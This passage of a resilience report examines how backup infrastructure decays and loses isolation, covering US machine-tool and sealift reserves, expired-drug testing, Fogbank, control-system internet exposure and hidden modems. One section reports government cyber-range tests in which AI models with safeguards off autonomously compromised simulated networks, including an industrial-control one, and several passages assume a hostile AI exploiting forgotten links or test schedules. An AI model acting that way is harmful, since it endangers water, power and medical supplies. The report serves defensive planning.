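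The Iberian blackout was a partial test of recovery without neighbours, since the dams restarted and formed electrical islands before the whole grid was back. Spain could probably have restored its power without France and Morocco, but more slowly. However, the engineers still had working telephones and control rooms, and France and Morocco were never going to lose power for the same reason on the same day. An AI emergency could disable the telephones, control rooms and neighbouring grids at the same time.

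A country can prepare for this by making some of the helpers independent too. For example, it could keep a few repair teams with their own clean computers, vehicles, fuel and radios, and assign each team in advance to particular water works and hospitals. For ordinary attacks, E-ISAC and SANS advise utilities to arrange mutual aid with trusted peers, hold spare equipment, and be able to run the grid as separate islands when some parts can't be recovered quickly. Mutual aid would be the least dependable of these in an AI emergency, because the peers would need the same spares at the same time. Spare parts on the shelf and the ability to run as an island would still work, and an operator can check both in advance.

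## Audits of stockpiles and mothballed plant

An operator can check a spare part or a standby generator before an emergency, but somebody has to keep doing and paying for the checks, perhaps for decades. The United States has long kept machine tools, cargo ships and medicines in reserve, and auditors and military commanders have measured how much of these reserves still worked. The country has also tried to resume making a nuclear weapons material after closing the plant that produced it. These programmes are good evidence of how a disconnected reserve would age.

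A reserve can fail in four ways: material decay, loss of skill, obsolescence and loss of funding. If a spare water pump is kept in a warehouse, its rubber seals may harden, the mechanic who knew how to fit it may retire, the town may replace its pipes and motors so that the pump no longer fits, or a finance ministry that has never seen the pump used may stop paying for the warehouse. Each problem needs its own remedy, since new seals are useless if nobody can install them, and a mechanic can do little if the company that made the seals has closed.

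### Machine tools in storage

The Second World War convinced Congress that the armed forces needed to store equipment before an emergency began. In 1948 it passed the National Industrial Reserve Act, which authorised the military to keep government-owned factories and a reserve of machine tools for immediate use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the tools in 1973 and 1984, and its auditors reached very different conclusions the second time.

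In 1973 GAO looked at the older and less valuable of the military's two stores at the time. This store held 11,400 tools, mostly lathes, grinders and milling machines from the 1940s and early 1950s, and schools had about 7,900 of them on loan. Most of the rest were at a depot in Terre Haute, Indiana, and auditors who visited thought the equipment there looked in good condition.

The later audit, GAO's *DLA's Restructuring of the Industrial Plant Equipment General Reserve* (1984), covered the newer store, and this time the auditors analysed the managers' records of age, condition and repairs. The store held 14,500 tools, which had cost almost $385 million. Their average age was well over 25 years, and most had sat unused for at least seven. At the largest depot, in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, about 26 per cent of the tools could work at full capacity without repair, about 20 per cent would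 run but not to specification, and about 54 per cent would not run at all.

The newer tools may really have been in a worse state than the ones in Indiana. But a visitor can't see a worn bearing through grease and fresh paint, so walking round a depot is a poor way to judge their condition.

GAO sampled 100 tools that Mechanicsburg shipped in 1983. Of the 53 that came from the reserve, 24 had taken 9.5 to 21.5 months to repair. Most of the delay came from waiting for parts. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and others would not make a small batch until they had collected enough orders. Many customers had started to accept unrepaired tools and fix them themselves. A 1981 review by the Defense Logistics Agency, which ran the reserve, estimated that repairing and delivering the tools in a mobilisation would take at least three to five years.

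A disconnected reserve would do worse than this, because it might have no way to order parts at all. A lathe that needs 14 months of work and a bearing from another state would be useless during the year a reserve should be able to cover.

### How often to test idle equipment

The Mechanicsburg tools had broken down without causing any trouble, because nobody was using them. Engineers call these hidden failures, and only a test reveals them. Suppose a standby machine fails at a constant rate of λ per year, and staff test it every T years and repair whatever they find. The chance that it still works t years after a test is e^(−λt). Since an emergency could come at any moment between two tests, the chance that the machine is ready is the average of that expression over the whole interval:

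availability = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table uses a failure rate of 0.2 a year, so a machine lasts five years on average. The last column is the chance that five such machines are all ready, if staff test them on the same day. A water works, for example, might need its generator, starter battery, fuel pump, hand switch and water pump all to work.

| Time between tests | One machine ready | All five ready |
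|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 96% |
| 6 months | 95% | 79% |
| 1 year | 91% | 63% |
| 2 years | 82% | 43% |
| 5 years | 63% | 20% |

The rate of 0.2 is an assumption, but the Mechanicsburg figures suggest it is reasonable. If every tool had arrived in good condition and then been stored for seven years, a rate of about 0.19 would have left 26 per cent fully fit. Many tools had probably arrived worn or been stored longer, so the true rate may have been lower.

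A works that needs five machines is much less likely to be ready than one that needs a single machine, because it stops when any of them fails. Testing the machines together helps a little. If staff test all five together every five years, the chance that all are ready is about 20 per cent. If they test each machine just as often but at unrelated times, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, because all five will rarely have passed recently. If the machines are spares for one another, so that any one would do, it is better to spread the tests out.

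The formula also assumes that machines fail independently, that a test finds every fault and causes none, and that staff repair faults at once and leave the machine as good as new. Real reserves are usually less ready than the formula predicts. If repairs took a year, a single machine tested yearly would be ready only 77 per cent of the time. Batteries, rubber and metal fail faster as they age, and damp in a warehouse can ruin a machine and its spare together.

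The last assumption is that the emergency comes at a random moment, but a hostile AI system that knew the test schedule could wait until just before the next test. A machine tested every five years would then have a 37 per cent chance of working, and one tested every year would have an 82 per cent chance. This is a reason to test often and at irregular intervals.

### Cargo ships ordered to sea without notice

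The United States keeps old cargo ships in port, ready to activate, because nearly 90 per cent of Army and Marine Corps equipment would travel by sea in a crisis. According to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, Transportation Command has tested this reserve since 1994 by ordering groups of ships to activate without warning. Each ship has five days to take on a full crew, make its quarters habitable and get its cargo gear working, and a sea trial commonly follows.

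In September 2019 the command held its largest peacetime test of the fleet, which had 61 ships with an average age of 44 years. It ordered 28 of them to activate on the first day, and the maritime historian Mercogliano, in *Turbo Activation 19-Plus*, counted 23 that got under way in time, or 82 per cent. gCaptain, a shipping news site, compared this with a goal of 85 per cent. In its own report three months later, the command said that only 40.7 per cent of the 61 ships were fully ready to support a major operation and blamed degraded readiness for likely delays, according to Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019).

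Both figures can be right, because the higher one is the share of the ordered ships that left on time and the lower one is the share of the whole fleet fit for the job. A ship can leave port with a fault that would matter on an ocean crossing with a full load. A planner who needed 20 working ships would keep about 24 at the higher rate and about 49 at the lower. Designers of a disconnected reserve would also have to choose what counts as a pass, such as whether a generator must only start or must power a hospital for a week.

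Routine reports are no substitute for such tests. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Navy's Military Sealift Command had misreported the readiness of 15 of its ships. The command calculated its total capacity by adding up the floor space of every available ship, apparently including those available only "with limitations". Readers of the total can see how much cargo would fit, but not which ships have faults.

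### Medicines past their dates

Stored medicines have held up much better than stored machines. Manufacturers usually give medicines a shelf life of one to five years, so an agency that discards stock on the printed date has to keep replacing it. *Use of Expired Drugs* recounts that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Defense Department began testing ageing stock in the late 1980s, after a request from the Air Force. Each year officials choose drugs by their value and how soon they expire, and laboratories test them batch by batch. *Threats posed by stockpiles of expired pharmaceuticals in low- and middle-income countries* reports that at least 88 per cent of the products tested have had their shelf lives extended by at least a year.

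Some medicines last decades past their expiry dates. *Expired Medication* describes a study of eight medicines that had expired 28 to 40 years earlier, in which 12 of the 14 active ingredients were still at least 90 per cent intact. *The use of expired resuscitation medications for life-threatening first aid conditions*, a review of laboratory studies, cites one in which solutions of naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, kept most of their strength for up to 27 years.

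Extending expiry dates saves a lot of money. If a drug has a three-year shelf life, a third of the stockpile has to be replaced every year. If tests add five years, as the FDA programme did for naloxone, the share falls to an eighth.

These results do not cover every medicine, because the FDA reviews drugs that already have good stability records. The 88 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to insulin, for example. A study of chemical strength also doesn't show whether an injection is still sterile. Even among the tested drugs, about one in eight did not get an extension of a year. At that rate, about three drugs might fail on a list of 26, the number of essential drugs in the American reserve of active ingredients, and staff could not tell which three without a laboratory. A reserve would therefore need to test its stock in peacetime and keep the results on paper, so that a pharmacist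 cut off from the FDA could look up how long each batch was likely to last.

### Fogbank

Testing a tablet or an engine is easier than checking whether an organisation still knows how to make something. The US government learned this with Fogbank, a material of secret composition used in thermonuclear warheads. American workers made it in the 1980s for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and the government later closed the production plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set out to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency by then had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

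The agency recognised the danger and planned for it. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years for practice runs, and in the meantime its staff would experiment in the pilot plant. The agency would also develop a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. The agency stopped funding the pilot plant after 2003 because it had moved the money to other warheads, although it resumed some of the work in 2004. It dropped the substitute early on because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

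In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, came a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to revive the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the new process made a purer material than the old one, but an impurity in the old material had been essential, so the agency had to change the process to put it back. The original workers apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered. If so, better records of what they believed they were doing would not have solved the problem, though a sample of their raw materials might have.

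People disagree about how much the lost skill was to blame. The NNSA's account, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes ordinary difficulties in starting complex production, made worse by retirements, and claims that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. A commentator at the same Center read GAO's audit as blaming poor planning and incompetent managers. GAO's evidence supports him on the delay, because the new plant's delay in opening almost exactly matched the warhead's delay in delivery. But the agency would have had much less work to delay if it had not needed two years to relearn the process.

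The eight years between the decision and the first refurbished warhead matter more for a reserve than who was at fault. The NNSA had national laboratories, a surviving pilot plant, money and working suppliers. A region cut off by an AI emergency would have none of these and would need antibiotics within months.

Skill shortages can also be harder to notice. Mark Buzby, the official in charge of the government's civilian reserve ships, told Defense News that he had enough mariners to activate the fleet but that crewing would suffer in a prolonged effort. The first crews need relief after a few months. Some of the ships are steamships more than 40 years old, and few young engineers learn to handle steam in their ordinary jobs because most merchant ships now run on diesel. A disconnected reserve that relied on old equipment would have the same problem and would have to train its own operators.

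### Equipment that no longer fits

The Grace Commission, a 1983 presidential survey of government costs, complained that automated machine tools had made the tools in the reserve obsolete because the new ones worked faster and held finer tolerances. It added that the old tools were better suited to small workshops that make a few each of many different parts than to factories that make thousands of the same part.

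Slowness was a serious criticism of old machine tools for weapons production, but it matters less in a disconnected workshop, which may make one pump shaft one day and a valve stem the next. A lathe from 1950 is slow, but it has no firmware for an AI system to corrupt. An old tool becomes useless when nobody makes its parts any longer, or when nothing it makes fits the equipment that people now use.

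Until 1984, the Defense Logistics Agency decided which machine tools to keep by looking at what the military had used in 1968, the peak year of the Vietnam War. Under its new plan, it would keep roughly five to seven times the average annual demand of the previous three to five years and sell off most of the rest. GAO thought this a reasonable substitute for proper wartime requirements. The rule suits a reserve that should resemble current industry, but it would eventually strip a disconnected reserve of the manual tools that made it safe, because demand for manual lathes falls as factories automate.

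A reserve's list of requirements can also go out of date. In the same audit that covered Fogbank, GAO found that the NNSA had tested a refurbished bomb, the B61, against a military requirement dating from the 1960s. The armed forces no longer needed the requirement, but they took four years to say so and then change it. Meanwhile, the agency spent time and money trying to develop a new material to meet it. A reserve could similarly keep storing parts for a water works that the town had rebuilt.

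Old and new digital parts have to be compatible. The *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, advises operators to store spare controllers that work with their saved programs, along with the licence keys, cables and engineering software needed to load them. It also advises keeping printed copies of the wiring diagrams and control logic. The guide recommends regular trial restorations on equipment that isn't running the plant, which would reveal a mismatch while there was still time to buy the right part.

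### What upkeep costs and why the money stops

GAO's figures give a rough idea of what storage costs. For fiscal 1973 the government budgeted about $572,000 to test, repair and preserve the older store of machine tools. That was about $160 for each of the 3,500 tools not on loan to schools, or 1.3 per cent of their original cost. Ten years later, the centre that ran the newer store spent $21.5 million, or nearly $1,500 per tool and 5.6 per cent of the original cost. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second includes the centre's other work and prices had more than doubled. Even with the higher spending, most of the tools at Mechanicsburg were unfit for immediate use.

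Employing staff costs more than maintaining machines. The $24 million for the idle assembly plant covered a single year and paid partly for keeping technicians in practice. A hypothetical reserve workshop might have $2 million worth of tools and ten staff who cost $80,000 each a year. At GAO's percentages, maintaining the tools would cost between $26,000 and $112,000 a year, while the staff would cost $800,000. A ministry that wanted to save money would look at wages first, and the building would still look just as well equipped after the staff had been dismissed.

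Governments have repeatedly cut this sort of spending. The school loan programme ended in late 1972 for lack of funds, with 136 applications, requests and inquiries from schools still pending. The NNSA underfunded the Fogbank pilot plant to pay for warheads it considered more urgent. In 2019 the Navy was responsible for paying to replace the ageing cargo ships but had not decided how to do it. General Reed of Transportation Command later told the Senate that replacing these ships was still among his needs.

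Auditors also push to cut spare capacity because it can look like waste, as the title of GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions* (1978) illustrates. The military then had 131 industrial facilities, and contractors ran 80 of them. The current U.S. Code limits the reserve to the minimum needed for immediate use in an emergency and requires officials to dispose of any excess as quickly as possible.

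That limit did not work because nobody knew the minimum. The armed services never told the managers of the reserve which machine tools the services would need in a war, so the managers invented their own requirements. Auditors and consultants complained about the lack of guidance from 1976 to 1984. The Logistics Management Institute, a consultancy, called the managers' decisions arbitrary and biased towards keeping equipment. A reserve without an agreed size is hard to defend when budgets are set, because nobody can show what the country would lose by cutting it.

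Without an estimate of how long an AI emergency would last, planners would probably do best to set and publish a target anyway, such as 15 litres of water per person per day for a year. The ministry could then see that halving the fuel budget would halve the time the reserve could supply that much water.

### Rotation through normal use

The school loans were one of the more promising ideas in the American system. Schools maintained the machines they borrowed, so the government paid nothing for upkeep, and students learned to use them. By the end of 1972, 394 schools in 44 states had almost 70 per cent of the national reserve. Similar loans from a disconnected reserve would deal with three of the four processes, because the machines would get regular use, the country would gain young machinists, and voters would see some benefit from the money.

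The government never tested whether it could recall the tools it lent to schools. Between 1964 and 1968, during the Vietnam War, the Defense Department took 1,190 tools out of the national reserve, all of them from storage rather than from schools. The loans therefore showed that borrowers would take the tools and pay for their upkeep, but not how quickly the government could get them back. A disconnected reserve might not need to recall its tools, because a school workshop with a generator, some steel bar and a teacher who can read a drawing can make pump parts on site.

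For consumable goods, rotation means selling the oldest stock to ordinary customers and replacing it. *United States medical preparedness for nuclear and radiological emergencies* reports that, for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of emergency medical supplies, the government is introducing arrangements in which suppliers manage the stock of drugs that also have ordinary uses. The government buys some treatments for radiation injuries and simply holds them, because they have few other customers.

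How much stock a supplier can rotate depends on sales. If hospitals use a million vials a year and each vial keeps for three years, a supplier can hold at most three million without some expiring. If hospitals refuse vials with less than a year left, the limit falls to two million. Saline and antibiotics sell fast enough to rotate, but radiation drugs and hand-cranked radios sell too slowly in peacetime.

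Rotating stock also means more deliveries, which an AI system could use to reach the reserve. For items that keep for decades, such as steel, valves and relays, it seems safer to buy them once and leave them alone.

### Surprise tests

Surprise tests are the best-supported remedy, because the 2019 exercise with the cargo ships showed how much such tests can reveal. Without it, Transportation Command would have had to rely on readiness reports like those the inspector general found to be wrong.

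The best tests make the reserve do its real work. U.S. Army's *Fort to Port to the Front Lines* describes a 2026 exercise in which a ship with a Ready Reserve crew carried Army cargo from Ponce, Puerto Rico, to Gulfport, Mississippi, where a transport battalion unloaded it. A reserve water works could be tested in the same way by supplying a town for a weekend from its own generators. Trygar's two tests a year for manual circuits would be a sensible minimum for anything a town could not do without, and monthly tests would be better for a chain of five machines.

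Testing only a sample of sites can miss serious failures. If a country has 20 reserve sites, five of them broken, and inspectors visit five at random, they have a 19 per cent chance of seeing only working sites. The government would then conclude that all 20 work.

Full tests burn fuel, wear out machines and sometimes break them. They can also interrupt essential services, so a water utility may prefer a drill scheduled in advance, with extra staff on duty. Such drills are useful practice but poor evidence of readiness. Inspectors could compromise by announcing a date range of several months and choosing the day themselves.

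### Paid trainees and small regular production

Loss of skill is slow and predictable enough to plan for. If a machinist works for 30 years, a workshop with six of them needs a new machinist every five years. Training takes about four years, so the workshop would have a trainee most of the time and would pay roughly seven people to keep six. The extra cost is modest, but only if the six have enough work, because a trainee can't learn from someone who has not cut metal for a year.

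Fogbank supports regular small-scale production more strongly than any evidence on training does. When the NNSA put money back into the pilot plant in 2004, staff there learned that certain techniques had a large effect on the quality of the product. Making a few batches a year from the 1990s onwards might have preserved that knowledge for less than the $69 million the agency eventually spent, although the cost of running the pilot plant isn't public. In a medicine reserve, the equivalent would be a sterile line that fills a small batch every month and sends it to local hospitals.

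### Plant with a peacetime job

Disconnectable plant covers its costs through ordinary sales. The military could rent out the spare capacity of its 131 facilities in the 1970s, and the current law directs officials to rely on private industry as far as practicable. GAO's *Property Management* (1992) similarly argued that the Defense Department could save money by reusing machine tools it already owned. Workers at a reserve drug plant with regular customers would practise every day and would notice a failing pump within hours.

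Regular customers also want low prices, quick delivery and electronic orders. A plant manager competing for their business has good reason to install remote monitoring and replace the old lathes with machines that run overnight, and each improvement makes it harder to run the plant in isolation. The owner would save money by reconnecting the plant, and would probably do so unless a contract forbade it and inspectors checked. A government could pay the firm to accept the restriction, for example with a fixed annual fee that the firm would lose if it failed an unannounced test with its network links cut. That fee would be easier to defend than paying wages at an idle workshop, since the plant would also be making something that people bought.

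## Surveys and tests of how isolated plants really are

Many plants have outside links that their owners have forgotten or never knew about. No one seems to have followed a group of isolated plants for years and counted how many stayed isolated, so the evidence comes from inspectors who have examined particular plants and from companies that scan the internet for industrial equipment. Inspectors can find forgotten links, but only at plants that let them in. Internet scans cover every country, but because they detect only devices that answer from the public internet, they miss a plant that an intruder could reach through its owner's office network.

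### What inspectors found in 2011

In May 2011 Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security told the U.S. House of Representatives that, in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found the plant's network separated from the office network. Inspectors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

McGurk did not explain how his department chose the companies, and those that invited inspectors may have differed from the rest. A connection to the office network is also less serious than one to the internet, and companies may have deliberately installed and guarded some of the 11 connections. But an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain why the inspectors found no separated plants. If one company in 50 had separated its networks, a random sample of 200 would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of including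 none of them.

These figures are old, but some of the equipment is probably still in use. McGurk said many of the control systems were already 10, 20 or 30 years old, and industrial controllers often stay in service for decades.

### Controllers that anyone can reach

In *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), Censys, a company that maps the internet, found about 134,000 machines running industrial control services on the public internet in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. In *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a report for the security company Bitsight, Umbelino (2026) found about 170,000 exposed internet addresses a month through most of 2025, based on 13 of the protocols (standard formats for exchanging data) that industrial equipment uses. Adding two more protocols raised the count to about 180,000.

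These counts are too high in some ways and too low in others. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to attract hackers, and Umbelino's filters don't catch them all. Devices on mobile networks also change address often. If a tenth of them changed once during a month, a count of addresses would be 10 per cent too high. Many of the rest run heating and lighting in offices, which a reserve could do without. But Umbelino's count leaves out devices that use only other protocols, and neither company can see the office links that McGurk's inspectors found.

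The trend is probably more reliable than the totals, because each company uses much the same counting method each year. Exposure has stayed roughly flat despite many public warnings. In November 2023 an Iranian group broke into a Unitronics controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Censys' *Research Report* (2024). The attack was widely publicised and the fix was simple, but Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) found that the number of exposed Unitronics controllers fell by only 2.8 per cent between June 2025 and March 2026. In the same study, exposure of a fuel-station system fell by 30.9 per cent.

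About 70 per cent of the machines Censys found are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has held steady for two and a half years, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026). Many are in substations, pump houses and other places where nobody works. A researcher who finds one can usually identify only the phone company that supplies the connection, so a warning may never reach the owner.

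The July 2026 attacks on American water utilities led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026). The alert adds that routine security scans often miss cellular modems, which operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed without any record. Cheek's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in Braham, Minnesota, attackers disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the city's well and treatment plant.

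Stockpiles can have exposed controls too. Umbelino's team found thousands of fuel-tank gauges online, most with no login required, and a reserve that stores diesel might well have them. He also reports that in March 2026 Jordan's cybersecurity centre said it had stopped an Iranian attack on the system that manages the country's wheat silos. The attackers had tried to spoil the strategic reserve by changing the temperature. Stored grain, fuel and insulin often depend on such controls, so they are easier to attack than a pallet of filters.

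Surveys from inside industry are less useful. Umbelino cites an estimate by the industrial security company Dragos that under 10 per cent of industrial networks have any monitoring. In 30 per cent of Dragos's 2025 incident investigations, the first sign was an operator's feeling that something was wrong. Dragos sells monitoring, and its clients are not a random sample. Even so, the 30 per cent figure supports keeping staff on site who know how a healthy plant looks and sounds.

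### Why the links return

Remote maintenance is probably the most common reason that supposedly isolated plants have outside connections. If a pump house is an hour's drive away and somebody has to check it every week, the driving takes 104 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that costs $5,200, while a modem might cost a few hundred dollars. Staffing cuts strengthen the case for a modem, because there may be nobody left to make the drive. Once the modem is installed, the utility will tend to hire and schedule on the assumption that it works.

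Replacement parts can also add network connections. Umbelino notes that many modern controllers have built-in web servers, and that some can send data straight to cloud services. A technician who replaces a broken controller from 1998 may therefore install one that can connect in several new ways. New sensors can also add connections, since many suppliers expect to collect the readings themselves.

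Some systems stop working properly unless they can contact another network. A machine tool may need to renew its licence online, and a plant may share logins or clocks with its office. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guide names certificate services as another such dependency. Machines use digital certificates to verify each other's identity, and these certificates expire. If the service that renews them is on the office network, an isolated plant may run well for 11 months before its machines stop communicating with each other. The quickest repair is to reconnect the plant to the office network, which ends its isolation.

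Telephone companies in many countries are also retiring the old analogue copper lines that utilities have long used for alarms and simple signals from remote sites. A utility that loses its line has to lay its own cable, use radio, send staff to the site, or accept a digital service from a phone company. The digital service is usually the cheapest, and it may well be a mobile connection like those Censys keeps finding.

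Each person in these examples adds a link to solve a real problem, not out of carelessness or hostility, and the link may stay for years after everyone has forgotten it.

### The risks of staying isolated

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide lists three risks of isolation, which operators also have to consider when they reconnect.

The first is missed software updates, which leave security flaws open and can also cause ordinary failures. Umbelino points out that two common computer time formats will run out of room in February 2036 and January 2038. Equipment not updated by then may get the date wrong, so a reserve built today would need to plan for both dates.

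Isolation also prevents outside specialists from monitoring a plant's network for intruders who got in before it was disconnected. Grove (2026), in *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore*, describes an Australian case in which state-backed hackers had the passwords of a company's own security staff and waited. Grove argues that monitoring has to continue inside the isolated network. His employer, Nozomi Networks, sells such monitoring, but the point is sound. The reserve would need its own staff to do this.

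Infected memory sticks are the remaining risk, because staff still have to carry files across the gap. Careful operators first check each stick on a separate computer, but the guide warns that this computer may miss updates and fail to recognise newer malware.

Isolation therefore protects a plant from remote attack but makes it weaker against anything that does get in. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations in December 2026 to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). Either approach is reasonable, but it is dangerous for a plant to stop updating because it is isolated and then gain a connection. If it missed 20 security updates a year for five years, one new modem would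 expose 100 known flaws.

### Twenty sites over ten years

Suppose a country builds 20 isolated sites and each has a 5 per cent chance of reconnecting in any year. If nobody checks them, the expected number still isolated after ten years is 20 × 0.95^10, or about 12.

The 5 per cent annual rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one, but a little carelessness would be enough to reach it. If a site could acquire a link in ten ways, each with a 0.5 per cent chance in a given year, its chance of acquiring at least one that year would be about 4.9 per cent. At an annual rate of 2 per cent, about 16 sites would remain isolated after ten years, and at 10 per cent, seven would.

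A planner could build 34 sites to end up with about 20 that are isolated, but would not know which 20. Staff at the others would wrongly believe that no AI system could reach them. In an emergency, they might trust screens that an intruder controlled, or unknowingly pass on false information over the site's radio.

Yearly inspections would considerably reduce the number of connected sites. If inspectors found and removed four in every five links, on average fewer than one of the 20 sites would be connected at any given time. If they missed half the links, the average would still be only about one and a half sites.

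The example also assumes that sites reconnect independently. Umbelino describes an installer who sets up identical controllers for 20 customers, so an attack that works against one works against all of them. If one contractor maintained the whole reserve and fitted remote access everywhere, all 20 sites could reconnect in the same month.

### What AI systems can do once a link exists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether models can take them over without human help. It reports the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

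| Simulated network | Published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small company, weakly defended | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
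| Zero Energy: company with strong security | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is the most relevant test range for a reserve. In April the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. A month later a newer version of the same model completed the whole range in three of ten attempts. However, the network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

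Zero Energy was a harder test, but it simulated a research company with no industrial equipment. AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault stopped one further GPT-6 Astra run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

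AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off. The network was small, had no real users, and had automated protection but no people watching it. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. For these reasons, Haigh said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

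These tests measured what a model does after it reaches a network, not whether it can cross a physical gap, so they don't weaken the case for a plant that really is isolated. They do give plants more reason to worry about a forgotten link. At $168 each, attempts on a thousand networks would cost $168,000, so a small utility can no longer assume that it is too unimportant to attack. A real attacker would still have to get into the network and obtain a model without safeguards, and Zero Energy provides little evidence about how hard that would be.

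### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

A plant with no outside links can still fail if its staff can't run it without AI. The AI may be inside the plant, or it may have been an outside service that was lost when the plant was disconnected. *The AI Resilience Gap*, written about British financial firms, calls a fallback "fictional" when an AI system has replaced a manual process that the firm has since closed or let decay.

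The paper sorts AI systems into three groups by how easily a firm could manage without them. A firm can replace systems in the first group with another supplier's model. It can lose those in the second and continue in a reduced form, for example by hand. If it loses a system in the third, it loses the service too. When a fallback doesn't really exist, the system belongs in the third group, even though the firm's records place it in the second.

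In one of the paper's examples, a company replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with an AI model, then deletes the rules. In the water utility from the start of this report, the equivalent would be a table showing which pumps to run at each hour of the night. Once the AI system chooses the pumps, nobody updates the table, so the version still in the manual becomes wrong when the town builds a new housing estate.

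The staff may also not realise they need the fallback, because an AI model can gradually become less accurate while still giving answers on time and in the usual format. The paper therefore recommends that firms decide in advance how wrong the answers must be before they treat the system as failed. For the utility, the threshold could be a tank level that falls below a set mark on two nights in a week, read from a gauge the AI system does not control.

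The reasoning is convincing, but the paper offers no data on how many fallbacks are fictional, and its examples are invented. Water works also have a simpler process than banks, and some of their equipment has a hand switch. Norsk Hydro's recovery in 2019 suggests that manual skill can survive for some years after a plant is automated, at least while retired workers are still available.

Owners could test whether their staff can run the plant without AI by switching off every AI tool for 72 hours and changing nothing else. They would record how long operators took to bring the plant under steady manual control, how many mistakes they made compared with a normal week, and which operators took part. If a utility has 30 operators and each drill involves six of them, two drills a year would cover everyone in two and a half years. After switching the AI tools back on, owners could limit them to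 giving advice for a few weeks while operators compared that advice with their own decisions.

A three-day test like this measures skill better than endurance. It is too short to exhaust the chemicals or the staff, so an operator who passed it could still fail in the second month. But it would reveal a missing pump table on the first night.

### Which remedies would keep a reserve isolated

*Physical separation* is the strongest remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone configuring a computer correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide describes software methods of dividing a shared network as minimally effective and suitable only as a temporary step. During 2026, AI agents in several tests got past isolation that depended on software settings. AISI made a setup error in Zero Energy even though a security company helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review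 the design, so a town's utility could make one too.

Separation costs more because the plant needs its own version of every service it used to share. The separation must also cover equipment that people forget, such as the controls for generators and cooling. A reserve could avoid relying on the guide's exception for scattered sites by making each site work alone, with people carrying messages between them.

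Data diodes, the one-way links that Vaughan proposed, are a useful addition. A diode pointed outwards lets head office see tank levels and pump speeds but prevents anyone from sending a command back along the same path. The main benefit may be that managers who can already see the readings have less reason to install a modem. A diode pointed inwards could bring in updates, but it would also let in malicious code. The guide adds that operators can install diodes wrongly. Many machines expect a reply before they continue, and a diode blocks it. A diode also doesn't block a second, forgotten connection.

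Some encouraging evidence supports *independent inspection*. Censys researchers found more than 400 control panels that anyone could reach online at American water facilities, and worked with the EPA to get the owners to secure them. BriefGlance's *Censys Formalizes Elite Cyber Unit to Map Global Internet Threats* reports a success rate of over 96 per cent, which would leave about 16 panels or fewer exposed. The article reads like publicity for Censys, so the figure needs confirmation. The owners of these panels were also easier to find than those of controllers behind mobile networks.

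Inspectors would have to visit a reserve, trace every cable, search for radio signals and compare each device with the plant's records, because a hidden modem may not respond to a scan from outside. The Australian guide also recommends regularly trying to reach the isolated network from outside, and outside networks from within it. These checks should be unannounced, since an operator who knows the date can unplug the modem beforehand.

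Laws that ban connection would be useful mainly as support for the other measures. A government can require a diode or an air gap in a small industry with regular inspections, as the US nuclear regulator does for reactor safety systems. A ban would also give engineers a good reason to refuse when a manager wants to save money by installing a modem. But owners can't obey a ban on a link they don't know about, and it is hard for a regulator to punish someone it can't identify.

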